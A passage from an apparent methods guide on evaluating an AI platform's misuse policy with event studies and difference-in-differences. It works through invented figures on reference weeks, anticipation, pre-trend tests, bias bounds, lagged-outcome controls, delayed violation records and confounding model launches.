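A notice, slow enforcement and users who learn to get around the rules would each produce a different pattern.

| Effect by event week (invented figures) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off notice that users forget | −1.0 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Enforcement that builds up | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| New refusals that users learn to evade | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
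| Notice and enforcement together | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.2 | −1.3 | −1.3 |

A notice has most of its effect when people read it. Enforcement works more slowly because investigators need time to find accounts and bans accumulate. New refusals may hold for a few weeks, until someone finds a wording that works and shares it. (The outcome in that row has to be completed misuse, since users who probe the new refusals may make more attempts than before.)

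The last row is the sum of the first two, but it looks like a single lasting change. A flat line is therefore weak evidence that only one change occurred and that it lasted.

Users can also adapt by evading the detector. Measured misuse then stays low while actual misuse rises again, so the event study wrongly shows a lasting reduction. Hand-labelled samples from the later weeks would help reveal this. Misuse can also appear too low in the newest weeks because reviewers have not finished reviewing them.

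### When one week's estimate contains another week's effect

When groups have different start dates, the regression fits the same β(e) to all of them. Abraham and Sun (2018) proved in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* that if groups respond differently, the estimate for one event week can pick up effects from other event weeks. Estimates for weeks before the start date can then differ from zero even if nothing changed before the policy started.

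Take three groups of equal size over three periods. The early group starts in period 2, the late group in period 3, and the third never starts. Trends are parallel and nobody reacts in advance. In its first period under the policy, misuse falls by 4.0 in the early group but by only 1.0 in the late one, perhaps because the company began where it expected the policy to work best. For this layout, the regression's estimate for two periods before the start is:

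β(−2) = 0.4 × (early group's first effect − late group's first effect) = 0.4 × (−4.0 + 1.0) = −1.2

An analyst would wrongly conclude that the trends were not parallel. The regression fits a single effect, −2.5, for both groups in their first period under the policy. That cut is too large for the late group, so the regression offsets it by estimating the group's permanent level 1.2 too high. This makes the group's ordinary misuse in period 1 look 1.2 too low. *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (2021) analyses the same arrangement of groups and shows that the estimate for the second period under the policy is also contaminated. In this example, that estimate is off by 0.3.

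The error can also hide a real difference in trends. Abraham and Sun found that it mattered in data on 2,813 older Americans who had been in hospital. In the regression, a hospital stay appeared to lower out-of-pocket medical spending and raise earnings, though neither result was statistically significant. When they estimated a separate event study for each group and averaged the results, weighting by group size, spending rose and earnings fell, as expected. The group-by-week estimators avoid contamination in the same way, and in the three-group example they correctly give zero for the period before the policy.

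If a rollout eventually reaches everyone, there is no never-treated group. Borusyak and colleagues show that a regression with an indicator for every event week except one then has no unique solution. Suppose the estimates are 0 in weeks −3 to −1 and then −0.5, −1.0 and −1.5. Adding 0.5 × (e + 1) to each, where e is the event week, gives −1.0, −0.5 and 0 before the policy and 0 in every week after it. Both sets of estimates fit the records equally well, because event time is calendar time minus the start date, so the group and week constants can absorb any straight line. The same records could therefore mean that the policy works better every week, or that misuse rose beforehand and the policy did nothing. Lecture slides from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) suggest also fixing a second, more distant week at zero. This identifies the correct estimates only if the groups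 moved in parallel between the two reference weeks.

Plots from newer estimators can mislead in another way. Roth (2024), in *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods*, found that some popular programs calculate the estimates for periods before the start date differently from those for periods after it. Suppose a policy has no effect, and the treated group's rate falls by 0.2 every week relative to the comparison group.

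| Event week (no true effect) | Week −1 as reference throughout | Callaway and Sant'Anna, default in R | Imputation, default in Stata |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | +0.8 | none | 0 |
| −4 | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| −3 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| −2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.0 |

The first column of estimates is a straight line through the start date, which shows that the fall began before the policy. The second is flat until the start date and then bends downward, as if the policy had begun to work, because the program compares each earlier week with the week before it but each later week with week −1. The third column jumps because its baseline is week −5 for the earlier weeks and the average of all the weeks before the policy for the later ones. For Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, Roth recommends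 using week −1 as the baseline throughout, which is an option in their software, but imputation has no equally simple fix.

### Late estimates that come only from early groups

Suppose one group starts in week 1 and an equally large one in week 5, and the data end in week 8. The policy lowers misuse by a constant 3.0 in the first group and 1.0 in the second. For event weeks 0 to 3, the average effect is −2.0. From event week 4 onward, only the first group has data, so the average becomes −3.0. On the plot, the policy appears to grow stronger after a month, although its effect did not change in either group.

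In Baker and colleagues' study of Medicaid, the US states that expanded the program in 2019 contribute only to event year 0, because the data end that year. Analysts usually handle this with a balanced event study, which includes only groups with data for every event week shown. In the example, the analyst could show both groups for weeks 0 to 3 or the first group alone for weeks 0 to 7. If there are only a few groups, plotting each one separately is even better.

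### When users react before the start date

If people respond to a policy's announcement before it takes effect, week −1 is no longer an unaffected baseline. Abraham and Sun mention research finding that American tort reforms influenced the supply of physicians before taking effect. Anthropic gave five weeks' notice of its 2026 policy, so if event week 0 begins on 12 November, weeks −5 to −1 fall after publication. The last unaffected week is then week −6, from 1 to 7 October.

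The next table keeps the earlier figures from week −1 onward, but here we assume the app's misuse stood at 13.0 until publication and then fell by 0.2 a week as users read about the new rules. The resellers are again an invented comparison group.

| Event week (invented figures, per 10,000) | App | Resellers | Estimate, reference −1 | Estimate, reference −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 13.0 | 10.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
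| −6 (last before publication) | 13.0 | 10.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| −5 | 12.8 | 10.0 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| −3 | 12.4 | 10.0 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| −1 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 0 (policy takes effect) | 10.5 | 9.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 8.0 | −1.2 | −2.2 |

With week −1 as the reference, the estimate for week 0 again leaves out half of the total effect. The estimates before the start also slope downward, and an analyst might mistake this for a difference in trends and reject a good comparison group. A slope caused by the announcement should begin around 8 October, whereas one caused by a difference in trends would probably show up in September too.

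Anticipation can also raise misuse, for instance if customers hurry to finish a project that the new rules will forbid. Misuse in week −1 is then unusually high, and using that week as the reference exaggerates the policy's effect.

A regression with a single policy indicator has a related weakness because its baseline is the average of all the weeks before the start, including those after publication. In this example, with data from week −7 to week 3, the regression would give −1.7, while the weekly effects average −2.1. The choice of baseline can matter even without anticipation. In Baker and colleagues' Medicaid data, the yearly estimates average −0.70 deaths per 100,000 adults, but the single coefficient is −2.53.

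Moving the reference week doesn't help if the comparison group reads the same news. Suppose the resellers' customers also became more careful in October, and their misuse fell by 0.4. Subtracting their change would remove 0.4 from the estimated effect of the announcement on the app. Because a public announcement reaches everyone at once, even if the rules apply to some groups later, the event study can recover only the extra response of the group whose rules are about to change.

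### Why flat estimates before the policy are weak evidence

Researchers commonly check for parallel trends by looking for small, statistically insignificant estimates before the start date. This check can miss a real difference in trends if the estimates are imprecise. In an earlier paper, *Pre-test with Caution* (2022), Roth examined how often that would happen. Roth searched three leading economics journals and found 70 papers with event-study plots, of which 12 had usable data and met the other criteria. None of the 12 discussed how large a difference in trends its data could rule out.

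For each paper, Roth calculated the slope of a steady difference in trends that the usual check would detect half the time. In the worst case, such a trend produced a bias larger than the paper's estimated effect, and a 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

Suppose, for example, that the policy does nothing and there is one estimate before it and one after, both equally precise. A steady trend moves the two estimates away from zero by the same amount in opposite directions. If the check detects the trend half the time, the analyst will also find a false policy effect half the time, instead of the 5% expected with a 95% interval.

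Reporting only the analyses that pass the check for a prior trend can increase the bias. Suppose the app's misuse falls by 0.3 per week relative to the comparison group and the policy has no effect. With week −1 as the reference, the estimates should be +0.3 for week −2 and −0.3 for week 0. Now suppose the week −1 measurement is, by chance, 0.3 too high. The estimate for week −2 becomes 0.0, so the analysis passes, and the estimate for week 0 becomes −0.6. The error hides the trend and doubles the false effect because both estimates use the same reference week. In Roth's simulations, this selection increased the bias for most of the 12 papers, and in one case it slightly more than doubled the bias in the first period's effect.

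The check still helps screen out bad designs. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) reports simulations in which the policy had no effect but trends differed moderately, and 71.7% of runs produced a false finding. Among runs that passed the check, the rate was much lower, at 24.9%, but still about five times the nominal 5%.

Whether the check makes published results more accurate overall depends on how many of the designs are sound. Suppose half of all studies have parallel trends and half have a bias of 1.0. If 95% of the sound studies and 50% of the biased ones pass the check, biased studies make up 34% of those that pass. If selection raises their bias to 1.5, the average bias among published studies is 0.52, about the same as the 0.50 without any check.

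Analysts can also keep trying comparison groups until one passes the pre-trends test, a danger Roth raised in the first version of the paper, *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* (2018). A platform's many regions, products and customer types provide many possible groups. If five unsuitable groups each have an independent 50% chance of passing, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. The company should therefore choose its comparison group before looking at the trends, or report all the groups it tried.

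A better test starts from the assumption that the earlier difference in trends was large, and rejects it only if the data clearly show otherwise. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023) describe proposals of this kind in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*. Suppose a weekly drift of 1.0 would explain away the whole estimated effect. An interval for the earlier drift from −0.3 to +0.5 rules out a drift that large, but an interval from −1.2 to +1.6 does not. Both intervals include zero, so both would pass the usual check.

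More weeks of data from before the policy make a steady drift easier to detect, but old weeks can be irrelevant. Roth notes that parallel trends in the years before 2019 would be of little use in a study of COVID-19 cases. On an AI platform, records from before the last major model release may be of just as little use for estimating how two products would have compared in November without the policy.

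### Putting bounds on the bias

Instead of deciding whether trends were parallel, an analyst can ask how far from parallel they would have to be to change the conclusion. Rambachan and Roth developed the best-known method, which Roth and colleagues summarise. One version assumes that departures from parallel trends after the start date are at most M times as large as the largest one before it. When the analyst applies this to week-to-week changes, the possible bias adds up:

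largest bias in event week e = (e + 1) × M × largest earlier week-to-week departure

The largest earlier departure in this section's first table is 0.4, when the estimate moved from +0.2 in week −4 to −0.2 in week −3. With M = 1, the bias is at most 0.4 in the first week under the policy and 1.6 in the fourth.

| Event week | Estimate | Effect if M = 0.5 | Effect if M = 1 | M at which the effect could be zero |
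|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.2 to −0.8 | −1.4 to −0.6 | 2.5 |
| 1 | −1.1 | −1.5 to −0.7 | −1.9 to −0.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | −1.2 | −1.8 to −0.6 | −2.4 to 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | −1.2 | −2.0 to −0.4 | −2.8 to +0.4 | 0.75 |

The conclusion that misuse fell is fairly robust for the first week. By the fourth week the estimate is slightly larger, but departures from parallel trends no bigger than those already seen could account for all of it.

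A long notice period makes this worse. If the reference week has to be week −6, six weekly departures can accumulate by the time the policy takes effect. With the same limit of 0.4 per week, the estimate of −2.0 for week 0 becomes a range from −4.4 to +0.4. A developer can get a more precise answer by keeping the gap between announcement and enforcement short, or by randomising who receives the notice.

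These ranges do not include sampling error, which can be substantial. For the first year of the Medicaid expansion, Baker and colleagues estimate an effect of −2.6 deaths per 100,000 adults. The largest departure before the expansion was about 4, so the range with M = 1 is −6.6 to +1.4. When they allow for sampling error, it widens to −11.1 to +5.1. None of the pre-expansion estimates was statistically significant, so the study would have passed the usual check.

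When the earlier estimates follow a clear line, a more suitable version of the method extends that line and limits how much its slope can change from week to week. Suppose the app had been falling by a steady 0.2 per week relative to the resellers before the policy, and the later estimates were the same as in the table. If the line continued unchanged, it would account for 0.2 of the fall in the first week and 0.8 in the fourth, leaving effects of −0.8 and −0.4. If the slope could also change by up to 0.1 each week, the first effect would lie between −0.9 and −0.7 and the fourth between −1.4 and +0.6. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) recommends such ranges when a straight line fits the earlier data poorly, and a single corrected estimate when it fits well.

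*Beyond Pretrends* (2026) proposes giving earlier periods different weights when setting the limit, rather than always using the single worst week. An analyst could, for example, decide in advance to give less weight to a week with a major outage.

Averaging across start dates can make the bounds look too reassuring. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) describes a case where a pooled estimate of +6.7 stayed above zero even when the bounds allowed for departures from parallel trends larger than any in the pooled earlier data. Pooling had hidden that some groups were clearly on different trends, and without those groups the estimate was close to zero. An analyst should therefore inspect the earlier estimates group by group before calculating bounds. The estimates should also share one reference week, because the default plots that Roth criticised can also distort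 the bounds.

### A break exactly at the start date

All these methods use data from before the policy to judge what could have gone wrong after it. *Synthetic Parallel Trends* (2025) points out that if the earlier trends were exactly parallel, the largest earlier departure is zero, and so is the permitted bias, whatever the value of M. Yet trends can be parallel for years and then diverge. Roth and colleagues repeat an example from Kahn-Lang and Lang, in which boys and girls grow at about the same pace until around age 13, when their average heights diverge. Boys also have their bar mitzvahs at 13, but the ceremony doesn't cause the difference in height.

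Readers usually find an event study more convincing when the estimates jump at the start date, because a gradual drift cannot explain a jump. However, a model launch or a new detector around that date can also cause one. If the weeks before the policy include an earlier launch, the largest departure in those weeks will reflect it, and the bounds will allow for another of similar size. Otherwise, the bounds allow only for ordinary fluctuations.

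Suppose the policy does nothing, and the estimate of −1.0 for week 0 comes entirely from a new model that reached the app before the resellers. With M = 1 and the earlier departures shown in the table, the bounds on the policy's effect would still run from −1.4 to −0.6, which excludes the true effect of zero.

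## Using past misuse as a control, and allowing for delayed records

Misuse can also fall just after a policy starts because the company introduced it in response to a surge that was about to fade. The usual remedy is to control for the lagged outcome, which is the misuse rate of an earlier week. A lagged effect, by contrast, is a policy effect that takes weeks to build up, as an event study would show. Records can also lag when the company has not yet found a violation that has already happened. An analyst who overlooks this delay may mistake a review backlog for a policy that works slowly.

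### A surge that would have faded anyway

Suppose a platform has 50 regions with 10,000 conversations a week each, and the underlying misuse rate is 10 per 10,000 everywhere. By chance alone, about four regions will record 15 or more violations in any given week. If the company puts those four under a new policy, their rates will fall back to about 10 the following week even if the policy does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Real surges can also fade on their own, for instance when a group of scammers finishes a campaign.

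Labour economists call the same problem Ashenfelter's dip. As Zhang (2026) explains in *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity*, people often enter job training after a temporary drop in earnings. Their earnings would have partly recovered without any training, so difference-in-differences counts that recovery as an effect of the program. A temporary dip or surge violates parallel trends because, as Roth and colleagues point out, the assumption allows only for differences between the groups that would have stayed the same without treatment.

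A rule for a whole region can still have this problem, because a company that watches regional misuse totals may change the rule in response to them, even though it wouldn't do so over one user's misuse. *Back to Feedback* (2025) makes the equivalent point about minimum wages. A state government won't react to one worker's job loss, but it may well react to employment in the state as a whole.

The earlier weeks of an event study don't always reveal the problem. Suppose the company introduces the policy in regions whose two-week average is high, and the chosen regions stood at 15 in both weeks before falling back to 10. An event study that starts with those two weeks would show a flat line, then a sharp drop when the policy starts. *Back to Feedback* and *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects via Dynamic Panel Data Methods* (2024) both construct cases like this, in which the trends before treatment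 are equal but the estimate is still biased. Adding weeks from before the surge would show the jump from 10 to 15.

Shahn (2022), in *When Do Outcome-Driven Treatments Break Parallel Trends?*, simulated 10 million subjects whose past outcomes influenced when they were treated. When outcomes fluctuated temporarily around a stable or slowly drifting level, parallel trends failed with every comparison group. They held only when each change in the outcome was permanent and the comparison group contained everyone not yet treated. Even with permanent changes, parallel trends failed when the comparison group contained only never-treated subjects, because those are mostly subjects whose later outcomes stay low. Similarly, if a platform tightens its rules wherever misuse surges, the never-treated regions are the ones that had no surge.

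Shahn concludes that difference-in-differences is perhaps better suited to measuring an intervention's unintended effects. If a company introduces a rule against malware because malware requests have surged, it could more safely use the method to test whether the rule drives away legitimate security researchers than whether it reduces those requests. The newer estimators for staggered rollouts don't remove this difficulty. Arkhangelsky and Imbens observe that many of them were developed with limited attention to how units came to be treated.

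### Two assumptions about the missing rate

Instead of assuming parallel trends, an analyst can compare groups that had the same misuse rate before the policy. This comparison relies on an assumption that economists call ignorability given past outcomes.

| | Parallel trends | Comparability given past misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | Both groups would have changed by the same amount | Groups with the same earlier rate would have had the same later rate, on average |
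| An earlier gap between the groups | Stays as it was | Shrinks as quickly as such gaps shrink among untreated groups |
| Most plausible when | Groups differ permanently and start dates don't depend on recent misuse | The company chose groups because of their recent misuse |
| Depends on using rates or their logarithms | Yes | No |

A simple lagged-outcome model has this form:

R(after) = α + ρ × R(before) + τ × D + error

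D is 1 for groups under the policy, τ is the policy's effect, and ρ is the persistence of misuse. If ρ is 0.6 and a group's misuse rate is unusually high, 60% of the excess remains in the next period. Estimating ρ requires many untreated groups with different earlier rates, because a single comparison group can't show how quickly gaps between groups shrink.

Suppose misuse falls from 15 to 11 per 10,000 in a treated group during its first week under the policy, while the comparison group stays at 10. The two methods give different answers:

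Difference-in-differences: (11 − 15) − (10 − 10) = −4
Rate without the policy, from the lagged-outcome model: 10 + 0.6 × (15 − 10) = 13
Effect, from the lagged-outcome model: 11 − 13 = −2

The lagged-outcome model attributes half of the fall to the fading surge. Its answer depends heavily on the persistence.

| Persistence | Predicted rate without the policy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | +1 |
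| 0.2 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 13 | −2 |
| 1 | 15 | −4 |

The two methods agree if persistence is 1, because none of the surge fades. If persistence is 0.2, the surge would have faded to 11 without the policy, so the policy had no effect.

Controlling for past misuse can bias the estimate when the difference between groups is permanent. In the earlier example of the consumer app and the resellers, the app's rate was 2.0 higher before the policy and 1.0 higher afterwards. If the app's rate would have stayed 2.0 higher without the policy, difference-in-differences correctly estimates the effect as −1.0. A lagged-outcome model with a persistence of 0.6 would instead predict that the gap would shrink to 1.2 without the policy, and would estimate an effect of only −0.2.

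Neither comparing regions with the same recent misuse rate nor using difference-in-differences works if the company decides where to apply the policy based on both a region's latest rate and its usual one. Suppose two regions each had a rate of 15 last week. The first is always at 15, and the second is normally at 10 but had a surge. The company applies a policy that has no effect to the first region. A week later, the first is still at 15 and the second is back at 10, so comparing them makes the policy appear to raise misuse by 5. Difference-in-differences gives the same wrong answer because both regions started at the same rate.

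Zhang's solution is to match units on their long-run histories as well as their latest outcome, which requires a long record before treatment. Zhang applied it to US family planning programs, which were more likely to start in counties with recently high fertility, and found larger reductions in fertility than difference-in-differences did. If temporary surges had been the only problem, difference-in-differences should have exaggerated the reductions. An analyst therefore can't always tell the direction of the bias from the treated groups' high starting levels.

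### The range between the two estimates

Analysts often can't tell which of the two assumptions is right, but they can report both estimates. The economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke showed in 2009 that in linear models the two have a predictable order. Ding and Li (2019), in *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment*, proved that this holds for other models too, under two conditions:

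1. Among untreated groups, a difference of 1 in the earlier rate goes with a difference of less than 1 in the later rate. In the linear model, this means a persistence below 1.
2. The treated groups' earlier rates are higher across the whole distribution, or lower across the whole distribution. If they are higher, then for any threshold, at least as large a share of treated as of untreated groups exceeds it.

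An analyst can check both conditions in the records. If the outcome is whether an account broke the rules in a given week, the first condition always holds.

When the treated groups started higher, difference-in-differences gives a more negative estimate than controlling for past misuse. In the example, the true effect is −4 if parallel trends holds and −2 if comparability given past misuse holds, so it lies between −4 and −2 if either assumption is correct. If both are wrong, it can lie outside that range. For example, the true effect is zero if the surge came from a single group of scammers who had already left and misuse would have dropped to 11 anyway. It is −6 if the surge was still growing and misuse would have reached 17.

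The choice between difference-in-differences and a lagged-outcome model matters more when persistence is further from 1 and the earlier gap between the groups is larger. Ding and Li reanalysed a study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage in 1992, and neighbouring Pennsylvania. Difference-in-differences suggested that the increase added 2.4 full-time-equivalent jobs per restaurant, while two versions of the lagged-outcome model gave 0.3 and 0.9. The estimated persistence in those versions was 0.29 and 0.48, and New Jersey's restaurants had started with about three fewer employees each than Pennsylvania's. In a study of how flood aid affected votes in Germany, persistence was almost exactly 1, and all the estimates were close to 7.1 percentage points.

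Park and Sasaki (2024), in *Matching ≤ Hybrid ≤ Difference in Differences*, compared estimates from these three methods with the results of randomised job-training experiments. In the main comparisons, difference-in-differences overstated the gain in earnings, and matching people on past earnings understated it. A hybrid, which applies difference-in-differences to people with similar earnings at some earlier date, fell in between. In data on school class sizes, matching mostly gave negative estimates of the effect of small classes on test scores, while difference-in-differences gave positive ones. When the range between the matching and difference-in-differences estimates includes zero, the conclusion depends on an assumption the data can't settle.

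When a policy follows a surge in misuse, difference-in-differences again gives the more optimistic estimate of the policy's effect. A company that reports only that estimate is choosing the end of the range that makes its policy look more effective.

### Why group constants and past misuse don't combine well

Over a short period, a regression that includes both a constant for each group and last week's misuse rate underestimates how much misuse persists from week to week. The economist Stephen Nickell derived this error, called Nickell bias, in 1981.

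In effect, the regression subtracts each group's average over all weeks from its rate in each week. Unusually high misuse in week 3 raises the group's average, so week 4 looks lower relative to that average even if its rate did not change. High weeks therefore seem to precede low ones more often than they do. *Dynamic Biases of Static Panel Data Estimators* (2024) describes the same mechanism in terms of errors. Subtracting the average mixes the errors of all weeks into every week, and last week's rate is correlated with that mixture.

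With T weeks of data and many groups, the bias in the estimated persistence is roughly:

−(1 + ρ) / (T − 1)

For a true persistence of 0.6, the bias is about −0.23 with 8 weeks of data and −0.03 with 52. (*Back to Feedback* gives an approximation with T in the denominator, which makes the first figure −0.20.) With 8 weeks, the analyst would therefore estimate a persistence of about 0.37. In the earlier example, that estimate gives a predicted rate of 11.9 without the policy and an effect of −0.9, less than half the −2 obtained with the correct persistence.

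Adding groups doesn't reduce this bias, so dividing the users into a thousand small groups would produce a precise but wrong estimate. Adding weeks does reduce it, but a year of records may span several model launches. Leaving out the lagged rate doesn't always avoid the bias either. *Back to Feedback* shows that ordinary two-way fixed effects and event-study regressions have a similar bias whenever treatment responds to past outcomes. *xtlp* (2026) reports it for panel local projections (regressions that predict outcomes several periods ahead), whether or not they include past outcomes.

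*xtlp* corrects the bias with the split-panel jackknife. The analyst estimates the model on the full period and on each half, doubles the full-period estimate, and subtracts the average of the two halves. This works because halving the number of weeks roughly doubles the bias. With 52 weeks and a true persistence of 0.6, the full-period estimate is about 0.57 and each half gives about 0.54, so the corrected estimate is 2 × 0.57 − 0.54 = 0.60. The method is less useful for estimating the policy's effect if every group started late in the year, because the first half then contains no treated weeks.

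A better-known alternative uses older values of the variables as instruments, meaning stand-ins that recent shocks have not affected. According to *Back to Feedback*, this can't work in the simplest designs where a policy starts once and stays in place. The policy indicator is zero in every period before the policy starts, so its past values can't predict which groups will start.

### Controlling for misuse the policy has already changed

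After the policy's first week, the previous week's misuse rate is the wrong control because the policy has already affected it. Suppose two groups would both have stayed at a rate of 10 without the policy, and the policy lowers one group's rate to 8 every week. In the second week, a lagged-outcome model with a persistence of 0.6 predicts that this group's rate would have been 10 + 0.6 × (8 − 10) = 8.8 without the policy. It therefore estimates an effect of 8 − 8.8 = −0.8, although the true effect is −2, because it attributes the rest of the reduction to low misuse the week before.

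The analyst should instead control for the last rate before the policy, or before its announcement if people reacted early, and estimate persistence separately for each later week. In the surge example, 60% of the extra 5 violations would remain in the first week, 36% in the second, 22% in the third and 13% in the fourth. The predicted rates without the policy are therefore 13.0, 11.8, 11.1 and 10.6. If the treated group stays at 11 throughout, the estimated effect is −2.0 in the first week but +0.4 in the fourth. The policy would then have only ended the surge a few weeks early, even though the fall to 11 lasted.

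Other controls can cause the same problem. Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, study variables that influence the outcome's trend but that the treatment also changes. On a platform, hours spent using the model could be one. Adjusting for hours after the policy starts removes part of its effect, but leaving hours out makes the groups less comparable. Caetano and colleagues show that adjusting for usage before the policy is enough if groups with the same earlier usage would have had similar later usage without the policy, or if later usage adds no information about the trend in misuse once earlier usage is known. In their study of workers who lost their jobs, methods that handled occupation in such ways gave earnings losses about 30% smaller than the usual approaches of adjusting for current occupation or ignoring it.

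### Violations that the company finds late

A detector that scores every conversation overnight records misuse with little delay, but user reports, human review and investigations of whole accounts can take weeks. The analyst should therefore assign each violation to the week it happened, not the week the company banned the account. If investigators ban 300 accounts on 20 November for scams from October, those scams belong to the period before a policy that started on 12 November. Counting them by ban date would make it look as if the policy had increased fraud.

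Dating violations by conduct creates another problem, because the company has had less time to find the newest ones. Suppose it finds 50% of violations in the week they happen, 75% by the end of the following week, 90% by the end of the third week and all of them by the end of the fourth. The policy does nothing, and the true rate stays at 12.0. An analyst who extracts the records at the end of event week 3 would see this:

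| Event week (invented figures, per 10,000) | True rate | Share found so far | Recorded rate | Found by the end of the following week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12.0 | 100% | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| 0 | 12.0 | 100% | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 90% | 10.8 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 75% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 50% | 6.0 | Not yet known |

The recorded rates look like the effect of a policy that takes a week to work and then halves misuse. The same records extracted a month later would show no change.

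A comparison group removes only part of this false effect. If the comparison group's true rate is a constant 10.0 and its violations take equally long to find, its recorded rate in week 3 is 5.0. Difference-in-differences then gives (6.0 − 12.0) − (5.0 − 10.0) = −1.0, because missing the same share of violations lowers the recorded rate more in the group with more misuse. The false effect is larger if reviewers are also slower in the treated group's language.

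One correction is to estimate the delays from older weeks, whose records are complete, and divide each recent rate by the share of violations the company has usually found by that point. For week 3 this gives 6.0 / 0.5 = 12.0. The correction doubles any chance fluctuation in that week's count, and it assumes the policy did not change the delays. If the company hires more reviewers along with the new policy and now finds 70% of violations in the first week, the recorded rate is 8.4 and the corrected rate is 16.8. Faster review alone would then make the policy appear to have raised misuse by 40%.

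The analyst can avoid estimating the shares by using equal observation windows, counting only violations found within the same length of time for every week before and after the start date. In the table's last column, that window ends with the following week, and the recorded rate is 9.0 throughout. Equal windows also keep the counts for older weeks from growing when an investigator goes through a suspicious account's history. If the window misses a quarter of violations, a real effect looks a quarter smaller, as it would with an imperfect detector.

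Even with equal windows, the comparison is valid only if the speed of detection stayed the same. If the company used to find 75% of violations within the window and now finds 90%, a constant true rate would appear to rise from 9.0 to 10.8. A four-week window would avoid this error here, since the company finds everything within four weeks at either speed, but the analyst would have to wait two more weeks for each week's result.

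Late records also complicate the control for past misuse. Suppose that on 1 October a company chose which regions would get the policy first, using a dashboard that showed only the violations found by then. The analysis should compare those regions with others that had similar rates on the dashboard that day, rather than similar rates in the complete records available in November. The company should save a copy of the dashboard when it makes the decision, because later updates will overwrite the figures.

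## Separating the policy from product launches and a changing user base

A comparison group can remove the effect of a concurrent change, such as a model launch or an influx of new users, from the estimate, but this depends on which groups the change affected, when, and by how much.

### Which changes the comparison group removes

Freedman, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2023) show algebraically in *Designing Difference in Difference Studies With Staggered Treatment Adoption* that a change that moves all groups by the same amount, such as a holiday, drops out of the estimate.

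A model launch drops out only if it affects both groups equally. Let λ(T) be the launch's effect on the treated group over the weeks being compared, and λ(C) its effect on the comparison group. If nothing else differs:

DiD = policy effect + λ(T) − λ(C)

Suppose the policy's true effect is −1.0 per 10,000 conversations.

| How the launch arrives (invented figures) | λ(T) | λ(C) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
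| Equally in both groups | −2.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| In both, but with more effect on the treated group | −2.0 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| In the treated group first | −2.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| In the comparison group first | 0 | −2.0 | +1.0 |

The situation in the second row can occur even if everyone gets the new model on the same day. For instance, new cybersecurity safeguards will change more conversations in a product for programmers than in one for schools. An analyst should therefore list every launch, price change and detector upgrade during the study, along with the groups each one reached, and check whether each could have affected the treated group differently from the comparison group.

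### When a launch always accompanies the policy

The obvious remedy is to add the launch to the regression:

R(g,t) = a(g) + b(t) + τ × D(g,t) + λ × L(g,t) + error

As before, a(g) and b(t) are the group and period constants, and D is 1 when a group is under the policy. L is 1 when it has the new model. If every group gets both in the same week, D and L are equal in every cell, so:

τ × D + λ × L = (τ + λ) × D

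If each group gets the policy and the new model at the same time, the records determine only the sum of their effects. If that sum is −3.0, a policy effect of −1.0 and a launch effect of −2.0 fit the data exactly as well as a policy effect of +1.0 and a launch effect of −4.0. Adding users, weeks or groups doesn't separate the two effects if every new group also gets both changes together, and neither does using a newer estimator. Statistical software typically drops one of the two indicators and reports a normal-looking coefficient for the other, which an analyst could mistake for the effect of the policy alone.

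Governments cause the same problem when they pass related laws together. Matthay, Hagan and colleagues (2021), in *The Revolution Will Be Hard to Evaluate*, measured how often this happens in 13 databases covering 502 social policies, such as tobacco, firearm and family leave laws. For 65% of the policies, the other policies in the same database explained more than 90% of the variation across places and dates. A researcher who controls for those other policies has little variation left for estimating one policy's effect. In simulations, this overlap increased the variance of the estimated effects by a median factor of 57, which makes the standard error about 7.5 times as large. An estimate of −1.0 with a standard error of 0.2 would be clear evidence of an effect, but a standard error of 1.5 would leave even the effect's direction uncertain.

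Matthay and colleagues suggest several options, one of which is to evaluate the whole bundle of changes. A developer that always pairs new rules with a new model can estimate their combined effect, provided some group got neither. The developer would then learn whether the release as a whole reduced misuse, but not whether rewriting the rules was worth the effort.

### When the dates differ

If some groups get the new model before the policy and others get the policy first, an analyst can estimate both effects. In this example, the launch lowers misuse by 2.0, the policy lowers it by 1.0, and a general trend lowers it by 0.5 per period.

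| Misuse per 10,000 conversations (invented figures) | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in period 2, policy in period 3 | 12.0 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Policy in period 2, model in period 3 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Neither | 11.0 | 10.5 | 10.0 |

In period 2, each change has reached only one group:

Launch: (9.5 − 12.0) − (10.5 − 11.0) = −2.0
Policy: (8.5 − 10.0) − (10.5 − 11.0) = −1.0

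Without the group that had neither change, the analyst could learn that the launch lowered misuse by 1.0 more than the policy did, but not how large either effect was.

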